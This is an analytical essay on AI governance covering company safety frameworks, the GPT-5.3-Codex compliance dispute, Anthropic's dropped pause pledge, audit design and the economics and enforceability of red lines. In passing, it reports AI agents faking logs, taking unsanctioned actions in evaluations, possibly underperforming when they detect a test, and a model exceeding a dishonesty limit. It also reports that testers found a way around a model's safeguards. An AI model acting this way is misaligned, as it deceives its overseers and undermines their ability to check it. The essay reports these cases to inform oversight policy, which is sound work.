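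*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the risk management group SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used vague phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

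These scores measure what companies promised in one document, so a careful company could score worse than a careless one with a longer framework. The criteria also describe an ideal that older industries took decades to approach. But a company could have reached 54% by copying its peers' best commitments, so inexperience explains only part of the weakness.

Making safety frameworks legally binding can give firms a new reason to keep them weak. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect, while its more detailed policy remained voluntary. The article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues.

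OpenAI similarly keeps two frameworks. It describes its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside it. There are legitimate reasons for having both. For example, California's definition of catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths, while the older framework concerns thousands. But the older framework lists particular safeguards for each level of danger, whereas the legal one mostly promises "appropriate" safeguards. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that a company had broken the vaguer promise.

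### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating for models that could, for example, automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. If OpenAI uses a model with that rating internally on a large scale, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

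*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore violated both its own framework and California law. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

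Both sides can cite the framework. Its list of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, which supports the Midas Project. But the description of the danger next to that list refers to a High model "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Under long-range autonomy, the framework also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. But if that report were the only duty, the separate requirement under cybersecurity would add little.

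*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, also favours the Midas Project. It noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. It was written ten months before the dispute, so the dispute could not have influenced it. Nolan's article also quotes a post by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous.

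OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but applied the rating because it could not rule this out. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement to conclude that the model fell short. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. It acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a formal safeguards report.

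This looks more like a favourable reading than an honest mistake, although OpenAI itself drew attention to the wording. No independent body had to resolve the question before the release. The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

Other developers have made similar choices. A week later, Google released an update to the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but the company first said that its evaluations of the older model applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had carried out additional evaluations. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty and argued that the limit did not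 apply to a coding model.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that unilateral promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some safeguards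 for future models, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers.

Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the pledge with separate statements of what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, to report on its risks every three to six months, and to have outside experts review those reports in some circumstances.

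This update was arguably justified. Anthropic announced and explained the change, and made it before reaching the highest levels in its policy. It says it considered defining the future safeguards so that they would be easy to comply with, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. But none of its reasons for the change was evidence that the models were less dangerous than it had thought, and uncertain tests and unattainable safeguards are, if anything, reasons for more caution.

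Anthropic's best reply is that pausing alone might not make the world safer if less careful companies kept going. That may be true, but Anthropic had competitors when it made the pledge, and every other developer can make the same argument. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many informed outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse the change, though it describes the company's framework as comparatively detailed.

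Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, offers a different defence. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. If he is right that it existed, a stricter self-imposed rule gives a company more reason to interpret its test results favourably. Loosening the rule removes both that temptation and the restraint. Letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would reduce the temptation without loosening the rule.

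OpenAI had relaxed its limits earlier. Before April 2025, it said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Its revised framework allows it to release more dangerous models with sufficient safeguards. It also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the reduction, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than that competitor. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

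A company may have good reason to revise its safety policy often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while its models were changing quickly, and the public changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at least lets outsiders see what it changed. SaferAI found that some developers had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

### When companies declare a threshold met

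Developers do sometimes reach conclusions that are inconvenient for them. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, although it could have kept disputing this. It also applied stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, without being certain its models needed them.

OpenAI acted against its immediate interests too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to develop new tests. It had lacked such tests when it judged GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy.

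These cases are evidence against the view that companies will always conclude they haven't reached their own thresholds. But Anthropic made its November declaration five days after METR published an estimate that put the acceleration at about the threshold, and it did so in a securities filing, where misleading investors can have legal consequences. Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause by then, so the declaration probably had smaller consequences for the company than it would have had a year earlier. The case supports outside scrutiny at least as much as it supports trusting companies.

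### What made auditors truthful in Gujarat

Outside audit is the most common remedy for these problems, and Illinois will require it of large frontier developers from 2028. But an auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing that relationship makes audits more honest.

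The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors apparently weren't taking them.

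The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They randomly selected about half to have audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
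- In the second year, auditors whose results were closer to the engineers' received higher fees.

To measure the effect, the engineers also checked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so their incentives mattered more than their character or skill.

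In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and lenient auditors would still attract more business without random assignment. Repeating only 20% of measurements is still effective, because an auditor who falsifies one measurement at each of ten plants has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

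An AI regulator could copy most of the safeguards used for pollution audits in Gujarat. It could charge developers a fee, choose their auditors, and have a second body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, repeat a sample of the tests. METR's arrangement with Anthropic lacks the most important protection, because Anthropic chose METR and can end the relationship. There are also far fewer qualified AI evaluators than there were pollution auditors in Gujarat, so assigning them at random would provide less protection.

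Checking an auditor's judgement is harder than checking a measurement, because experts can disagree in good faith about whether a safety case is convincing, whereas two engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar results. Repeat checks would work best for specific facts, such as a model's test score, whether a safeguard was running, or whether staff responded to an alert.

An honest audit also achieves little if the standard is weak. Gujarat's auditors compared pollution with a legal limit that the plants had not set themselves. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards before release, it took about ten hours to develop a way around them. The method worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests when the testers could make up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI published this result and released the model anyway, judging that its other protections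 were sufficient. The test was independent and the report was truthful, but no outside limit defined an unacceptable result.

Gallagher compares this with accounting, where an independent board writes the standards that American companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details. A similar board for AI could let developers propose those details but require them to get its approval before adopting or later loosening them.

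## The argument that ignorance and rarity favour fixed limits

A board that approves developers' standards would still have to decide whether some things should be off limits regardless of a developer's assessment. Critics of process rules think some should be, and they argue from the same premises as defenders, that catastrophes are rare and regulators' knowledge is limited.

### The same premises, a different conclusion

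Put step by step, the counterargument is:

1. The hazards of frontier AI are poorly understood, so a developer's own assessment of them is unreliable.
2. Catastrophes are too rare to observe, so nobody will learn in time that a developer's process is failing.
3. Most of the expertise sits inside the firms, so outsiders cannot tell diligence from show.
4. Some limits should therefore hold whatever the developer's assessment concludes, and a developer that wants to go further should have to prove that it is safe.

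*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, takes the third step explicitly. ARI accepts that companies hold the deep technical knowledge and wants it to inform federal standards. But it argues that firms that might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them, and that government should have the final say.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the other three steps alone. They are reasons to distrust the developer's judgement, but the officials who set a limit usually know even less than the developer. Supporters of process rules have to assume that firms will use their discretion well or that someone can check whether they do, while supporters of fixed limits have to assume that officials can set a limit where the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits lost. Whether officials can do this depends partly on how large the harm and the benefits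 are.

### A ban and a process rule compared in dollars

Suppose that some activity, such as releasing a new kind of model, is worth $50 billion if it is safe. There is a 1% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it causes $10 trillion in harm. (All these figures are invented.)

A ban gives up $50 billion in the 99% of cases where the activity is safe, so its expected cost is $49.5 billion. Without a ban or any other precaution, the expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. If a process rule leads the developer to catch the danger with probability d, the expected cost falls to (1 − d) × $100 billion. The process rule is therefore better than the ban only if d is above 0.505, meaning the developer would catch the danger more than about half the time.

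The premises imply that nobody can observe d, because only dangerous cases reveal it and only about one activity in 100 would be dangerous. Catching three dangerous cases in a row would be weak evidence of a high d, since a process with a d of 0.5 would do that one time in eight. A miss would be more informative, but it would cost $10 trillion. A developer could instead run drills, planting a known danger in a model to see whether its staff find it. But drills measure how well staff catch dangers that someone thought to plant, which are presumably easier to catch than those nobody has imagined.

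The answer also changes with the chance of danger:

| Chance that the activity is dangerous | Expected cost of a ban | Expected harm with no precautions | How often the process must catch the danger to beat a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $49.95 billion | $10 billion | Never: it is better even if it catches nothing |
| 0.5% | $49.75 billion | $50 billion | 0.5% of the time |
| 1% | $49.5 billion | $100 billion | 50.5% |
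| 2% | $49 billion | $200 billion | 75.5% |
| 10% | $45 billion | $1 trillion | 95.5% |

If the risk is 0.1%, the ban is a mistake even if the developer's process is worthless, but at 10% the process has to be nearly perfect to be the better choice. Experts on catastrophic AI risk could easily disagree by that much, and their disagreement favours the ban. If half of them say 0.1% and half say 10%, the average is about 5%, and the process must catch the danger 91% of the time. The average depends almost entirely on the high estimate, so anyone who can get an alarming number taken seriously can strongly influence the result.

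A total ban is also the crudest kind of limit. Suppose instead that regulators ban only the most dangerous part of the activity, which gives up 20% of the benefit and removes 80% of the danger, and apply a process rule to the rest. The expected cost is $9.9 billion plus (1 − d) × $20 billion. This is lower than the cost of the total ban for any value of d, and lower than the cost of the process rule alone unless d is above 0.88. The result agrees with the delegation model, in which a cap improves on full discretion, but it assumes that regulators can identify the dangerous part.

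### Who has to prove what

When nobody can measure d, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a developer's process would miss the danger more than half the time, it will fail and the release will go ahead. If the developer must instead show that its process would catch the danger more than half the time, it will fail on the same evidence and the release will stop.

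Putting the burden on the developer is a form of the precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) sums up as being cautious until safety is established. Under a much weaker form of the principle, a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. Sunstein calls this weak form sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He objects to strong forms because precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against every unproven risk would forbid both acting and holding back. For example, a model that regulators keep off the market might have helped to find a medicine.

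*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues for a strong form of fixed limits for AI. Policymakers and experts would define a line precisely enough to test, and developers would then have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross it. The essay compares this with nuclear power, where operators must prove that failure is extraordinarily unlikely, even if they don't yet know how to design such a plant. On this view, the required level of safety should depend on how much protection people need rather than on what developers can achieve.

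The essay concedes that developers of today's large language models "probably" cannot provide this proof, because the models' inner workings are too opaque and people keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. A strict burden of proof would therefore act as a ban on many existing systems, and its supporters would have to justify the losses a ban would cause.

The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because reactor engineers can estimate risk from failures they understand. When nobody could prove how reliable aviation software was, regulators accepted evidence of good practice instead. A workable burden of proof for AI has to be one that a careful developer could meet, such as showing that outside experts spent a stated amount of effort trying to defeat a safeguard and failed.

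### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A common argument for restraint is that some mistakes can't be undone. If a government leaves a valley wild this year, it can still build a dam there next year, but it can't remove a dam and get the old valley back. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent. The benefit of waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

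In the dollar example, suppose no process can detect the danger today, but a year of research would have an 80% chance of revealing it. Suppose also that the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth.

- Going ahead now has an expected value of −$50.5 billion.
- A permanent ban has a value of zero.
- Waiting a year, then going ahead unless the research finds a danger, has an expected value of about $24.6 billion.

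In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turns this reasoning into a principle. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He adds a separate principle that regulators should take special precautions against worst cases when the outcome could be catastrophic.

But waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime. That is a problem for critics of process rules, who argue that catastrophes are too rare to learn from. If they are right, a delay doesn't teach much by itself.

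*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how society learns about a new technology's risk by waiting. The technology either will or won't lead to a disaster, and society becomes more optimistic as time passes without one. Suppose people start with a 10% belief that a disaster is coming, and that if it is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10% a year. Ten years without a disaster reduce their belief to 3.9%. If the rate is 1% a year, their belief falls only to 9.1%. When catastrophes are very rare, society learns little by waiting, so the value of a delay has to come from research, testing or better defences.

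Acemoglu and Lensman assume that some industries could not stop using the technology after a disaster. They find that society should then adopt it gradually, and that firms adopt it too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each industry could correct this. Where such a tax is not feasible, society can still benefit from banning the technology in the industries with the most potential for harm, until the risk has fallen far enough. They also find that when potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because the harm it could do also grows.

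Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that these results depend on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If harms appear only in use, people learn nothing about them by delaying adoption.

For example, suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it is harmful and also causes damage of 3 in each. Adopting it in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. If people can stop when they see damage, they continue only if the technology is safe, which adds 0.6 and brings the total to 0.4. If they can't stop, the second period loses another 0.2, and the total is −0.4.

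Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as misinformation and job losses, which he notes have precedents. His argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because learning about one from experience means suffering it. It still partly applies, since limited use can reveal precursors, and he finds that some early adoption can be worthwhile even when it is irreversible.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it decided alone, using only its own information. It then makes that path a cap on the firm, which may go slower. The cap moves as the regulator learns more.

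They prove that, whatever the firm knows, society does at least as well under this cap as it would if the regulator made every decision itself. No other scheme of limits or charges in their model has a better worst-case guarantee. The firm in the model is more willing to take risks than society is, so when it chooses to stay below the cap, it has a reason for caution that society would share.

This is the most direct theoretical support for a limit that ignores the firm's own assessment. But the proof assumes that the firm also loses if the technology is harmful, though less than society does, and that the regulator starts with a reasonable estimate of the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it.

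### Weitzman on limits where damage rises steeply

A regulator that wants more safety can also charge firms for the risks they create. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) examines when a planner that is unsure of a firm's costs should set a price and when it should fix a quantity. If the planner sets a price, the firm adjusts to its true costs, so the planner can't be sure how much safety it will get. Fixing a quantity makes the amount of safety certain, but that amount may turn out to be needlessly expensive.

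For small errors, Weitzman calculates the advantage of a price over a quantity as:

σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about the cost of a little more safety. C″ is positive and measures how quickly that cost rises as safety increases. B″ is negative and measures how quickly the benefit of a little more safety falls. Suppose σ² and C″ are both 1. If B″ is −3, the result is −1, so the quantity is better. If B″ is −0.5, the result is 0.25, so the price is better. The quantity is better when the benefits curve more sharply than the costs, which means that falling slightly short is very damaging.

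Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might produce too few, which would be a disaster. He suspected that planners who don't know the shape of the cost and benefit curves will often prefer to set quantities, to avoid "very bad planning mistakes". An AI safeguard could have a similar threshold if a small weakness were enough to let a novice build a weapon.

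Two of his other points also favour limits for frontier AI. Prices work better when there are many independent producers, because they shift the work to whoever can do it most cheaply. But only a few companies build frontier models, and they use similar technology. Prices also require measuring the regulated quantity on a continuous scale, which nobody can do for the catastrophic risk a developer creates, whereas a limit may need only a pass-or-fail test.

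This theory gives advocates of red lines less support than they might hope for. Weitzman compared limits with prices, and a process rule is neither, so his result applies more directly to the choice between limits and liability. Uncertainty about the benefits of safety also drops out of his formula unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. Not knowing how dangerous AI is therefore harms limits and prices equally, and limits are favoured only if damage rises steeply. Knowing that it does requires a fairly good understanding of the hazard.

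The same test can favour prices. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, applied it to greenhouse gases and found that a price brings several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. Climate damage depends on the gas accumulated over many years, so emitting slightly too much in one year does little extra harm. Some AI harms, such as a gradual spread of misinformation, may be more like climate damage than like a rescue flight.

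Weitzman also assumed that the planner knows the probabilities. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, examines a method for cases where several probability distributions remain possible. The method judges each policy by its highest expected cost under any of them. If the chance of danger in the dollar example could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, this method requires the process to catch the danger about 95% of the time. That strongly favours the ban, but the result depends on which probabilities someone chose to rule out.

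### Rare harms but frequent releases

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of making and applying precise rules with those of broad principles, known as standards. Officials work out a rule's content once, before people act, but someone has to work out what a standard requires in each case. Rules therefore look better the more often the law applies.

Precise limits can be worth drafting even if catastrophes are rare, because the cost of a rule depends on how often the regulated conduct occurs, and companies test and release models all the time. Suppose a precise limit costs $20 million to write and $100,000 per release to apply, while a general duty costs $2 million to write and $1 million per release to apply. The limit becomes cheaper overall after 20 releases. Twelve developers that each released three models a year would pass that number in about seven months.

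The calculation assumes that one decision fits many cases. If AI changed so quickly that officials had to rewrite the limit every six months, the limit would cost $21.8 million for each batch of 18 releases, more than the general duty. Kaplow's argument supports precision in general, and process duties can be precise too.

When the harm is catastrophic, timing matters more than drafting costs, because a court that applies a general duty after the disaster acts too late. A supervisor who reviews each release beforehand can act in time, but only if they can tell good work from bad, and the third step of the counterargument is that they cannot.

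### When a limit is wrong, costly, avoidable or out of date

Coglianese and Crum argue that a fixed limit requires regulators to know exactly which actions and outcomes to write into it. A badly placed limit can be worse than none. In the dollar example, a limit that gives up 20% of the benefit but removes only 5% of the danger costs $9.9 billion and prevents at most $5 billion of expected harm, so the process rule would do better without it. If d is 0.5, a limit that gives up 20% of the benefit has to remove about 20% of the danger to be worthwhile.

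Koh and Sanguanmoo offer a possible example in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wrote in June 2026 that this seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence, since a harm with a 1% chance of happening usually doesn't happen. The learning is a better reason, because studying GPT-4 for longer would probably not have revealed how later models behave.

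Advocates of limits can reply that the letter based its limit on a model's general power, which is a poor proxy for danger. Officials need less foresight to forbid a specific event, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission during a test, though they still have to word the limit so that an inspector can apply it.

Limits can also deny people large benefits, and Coglianese and Crum think rigid barriers would do so for AI. If the activity in the example were worth $5 trillion instead of $50 billion, a ban would cost far more than the $100 billion of harm it could prevent. Some of these losses are permanent, since a patient who dies while regulators delay a medicine cannot benefit when they allow it. The OECD says that the losses a policy causes can be irreversible, as can the harms it prevents. This objection is strong against limits on all powerful models, but much weaker against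 a limit on helping strangers design a pathogen, because few legitimate customers need that help.

A strict country might drive development elsewhere. Suppose the process at home would catch the danger 30% of the time and a foreign one only 10%. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the process rule at home costs $70 billion, and a ban costs $49.5 billion if nobody escapes it but $90 billion if the activity moves abroad. The ban is better only if the chance of relocation is below about one half.

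For this reason, the essay on global red lines calls for an international agreement to set a minimum that competition cannot weaken. Without such an agreement, a country can still apply its limits to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based. That gives a developer less reason to move if it needs the country's customers, but it doesn't stop dangerous work inside a foreign laboratory.

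Finally, limits are hard to revise. Weitzman noted that planners have to live with the consequences of an order until they change it. An executive agency can usually change a limit faster than a legislature can, but Weitzman warned that an agency with the flexibility to change prices may be in more danger of giving in to special interests. The anti-discrimination and banking cases suggest that firms would use any flexibility they were given.

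Defenders of limits can fairly say that a government can relax a limit that proves too strict but can't reverse a catastrophe. However, a ban reduces the experience that could show it was mistaken, as Gans's argument implies, so a bad limit could last a long time. A legislature could reduce that risk by funding research on the forbidden activity, allowing small supervised trials, and stating in advance what results would justify loosening the limit. Someone other than the developer would have to judge whether the results met that standard.

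## Whether catastrophic AI outcomes can be written as enforceable red lines

A fixed limit restrains a developer only if someone else can tell when the developer has crossed it. Almost everyone would accept the rule that AI must never cause a catastrophe, but an inspector could not use it to check a developer's everyday work. Much of the dispute over red lines for AI is about whether anyone can write rules that inspectors can check.

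### Four tests and five candidate lines

An enforceable line should pass four tests:

- Agreement: two competent inspectors with the same access would usually reach the same verdict.
- Warning: a crossing shows early enough for someone to prevent the harm.
- Relevance: systems that cross the line are dangerous, and systems that don't are fairly safe.
- Robustness: a firm can't easily comply on paper while doing what the drafters wanted to stop.

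A speed limit does well on all four criteria. Two police officers with radar guns get the same reading, they can get it before a crash, faster driving kills more people, and drivers can't easily disguise their speed.

Legislators can set red lines for AI on a model's inputs, its capabilities, its behaviour, how people use it, or the catastrophic outcome itself. An example of each shows what they gain and lose by choosing one kind over another.

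A law could define a red line by its outcome, for example by forbidding the release of a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths. Inspectors can count the deaths, though they may argue about whether the model or its user was responsible. This line is relevant, and a firm could hardly hide crossing it, but it gives no warning because it is crossed only after the deaths have occurred. Drafters could instead forbid a high probability of mass deaths, but inspectors would then have to agree on a probability that no record of rare events can settle.

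A capability line might forbid serious help with biological weapons. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Regulators would have to decide what counts as substantial. Suppose they choose a doubling of a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory tasks, from 10% to 20%. They run a trial in which half the novices use the model and the other half use only the internet, and the model fails the test if the difference is statistically significant.

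With 150 novices, such a trial has only about a 40% chance of detecting a model that doubles their success rate. Two inspectors who each ran one would disagree 48% of the time. Each would need about 660 novices to bring that below 10%. A written exam for the model is much cheaper and gives more consistent scores, but a model that can give textbook answers may be little help at a laboratory bench. Either test can be run before release, but a developer could skew the results by putting little effort into prompting the model, and the model might underperform if it detected the test.

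IDAIS also proposes a behavioural red line, which would rule out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it. Inspectors could check a ban on actual copying fairly easily by looking for the model's weights on machines where nobody authorised them. They would find it much harder to agree on what counts as improvement. An attempt at copying during a test would be a useful early warning, and tests do reveal unauthorised behaviour. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. But if a model did escape, it might be too late to reverse. A developer could also get around the red line by approving everything in advance,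 and agents can tamper with the evidence, as OpenAI's did when they faked some of their logs in July 2026.

A ban on AI control of nuclear launch prohibits a use of AI, so armed forces would violate it when they install the system, which could be years before a war. A wiring diagram would show whether a launch order can go out without a human, but not whether the officer approves whatever the computer recommends. To test that, inspectors could plant false alarms in drills and count how many the officers reject. Few governments would let foreign inspectors do this, so each government would mostly be checking its own compliance.

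A red line on inputs could cap training computation. Engineers can estimate a training run's computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Two inspectors would get nearly the same answer, and could do so before training started.

But the cap has become a poor measure of danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were relying on the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, just as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*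 (2026). A cap at that level would have allowed these models, including some that advanced the frontier. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a fixed cap would allow models as capable as those that once needed nine times the capped amount of computation.

| Candidate line | Agreement | Warning | Relevance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mass deaths (outcome) | Good, except on who was responsible | None | Complete | Good |
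| No serious help with biological weapons (capability) | Poor without large trials | Good, before release | High | Depends on honest testing |
| No self-replication without approval (behaviour) | Good for copying, poor for improvement | Good if it happens in a test | Partial | Poor |
| No AI control of nuclear launch (use) | Good on wiring, poor on human judgement | Good | Complete, for one danger | Depends on access |
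| No training above a set computation (input) | Good | Earliest of all | Low | Poor, as methods change |

A red line set closest to the harm gives regulators no warning. One set early, such as at the training run, is the easiest to check but the least reliable sign of danger, because much can happen between training and a catastrophe. An early line therefore covers many harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

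Suppose that four out of 100 models could seriously help someone build a weapon, and that a computation cap blocks the ten largest models, including two of those four. The cap then blocks eight harmless models and misses two dangerous ones. A trial that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones would miss about one dangerous model and block about five harmless ones, but regulators would have to run 100 large trials. Testing only the ten largest models would save money but leave two of the dangerous ones untested.

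The nuclear red line comes closest to avoiding this trade-off because it covers one decision that everyone already knows is dangerous, but it doesn't address any other route to catastrophe.

### The Global Call and the missing lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two non-profit groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" international red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement.

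The text contains no red lines. The organisers' FAQ defines them as bans on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its examples include bans on giving AI authority over nuclear launch, deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and developing systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. The organisers endorse none of the examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

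Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that the examples were not clear lines either. He takes a red line to mean an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action. He thought AI had arguably already crossed the line in the weapons example. He saw models improving steadily on self-replication tests, with no obvious place to stop. He wrote three deliberately bad red lines, including a ban on AI systems that communicate anything inaccurate, and said he could not tell what separated them from the official examples. He also feared that people had signed with very different policies in mind.

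Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's lead organisers, replied that negotiators would have to settle the exact wording. He wrote that putting a specific red line in the text would probably have ended the project, and that even the core team was unsure how to word one. He thought some versions were worse than nothing. He agreed that concrete lines were the next step and suggested that a technical body could define the thresholds and update them as the science changed.

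Segerie also argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. His example was a limit of one in 10,000 on the yearly chance of catastrophe from a nuclear plant or an aircraft, where adding or removing a zero would matter less than having a limit at all. He is right, but people still need a way to tell whether an arbitrary limit has been crossed. Drivers can check a speedometer against a speed limit, and nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident with risk models. Habryka's objection holds where nobody can make such a measurement, which was the case for most of the campaign's examples on AI behaviour.

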